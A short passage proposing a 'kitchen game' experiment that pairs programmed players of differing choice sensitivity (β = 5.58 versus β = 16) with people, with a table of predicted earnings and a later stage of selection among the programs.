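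The kitchen game would make a practical first test. An experimenter could program some players with β = 5.58 and others with β = 16, pair each with a person for many rounds and compare what the programs earn. Which program is predicted to earn more depends on how people respond.

| If people behave like | Program with β = 5.58 earns | Program with β = 16 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp learners (β = 16) | 0.90 | 0.73 |
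| Noisy learners (β = 2) | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Someone who never cleans | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The noisier program should be well ahead if people respond sharply to small gains, and slightly behind if they refuse to clean. In a second stage, the experimenter could add selection by replacing the lowest-earning programs with slightly altered copies of the highest-earning ones, then check whether the programs' sensitivity stops rising.
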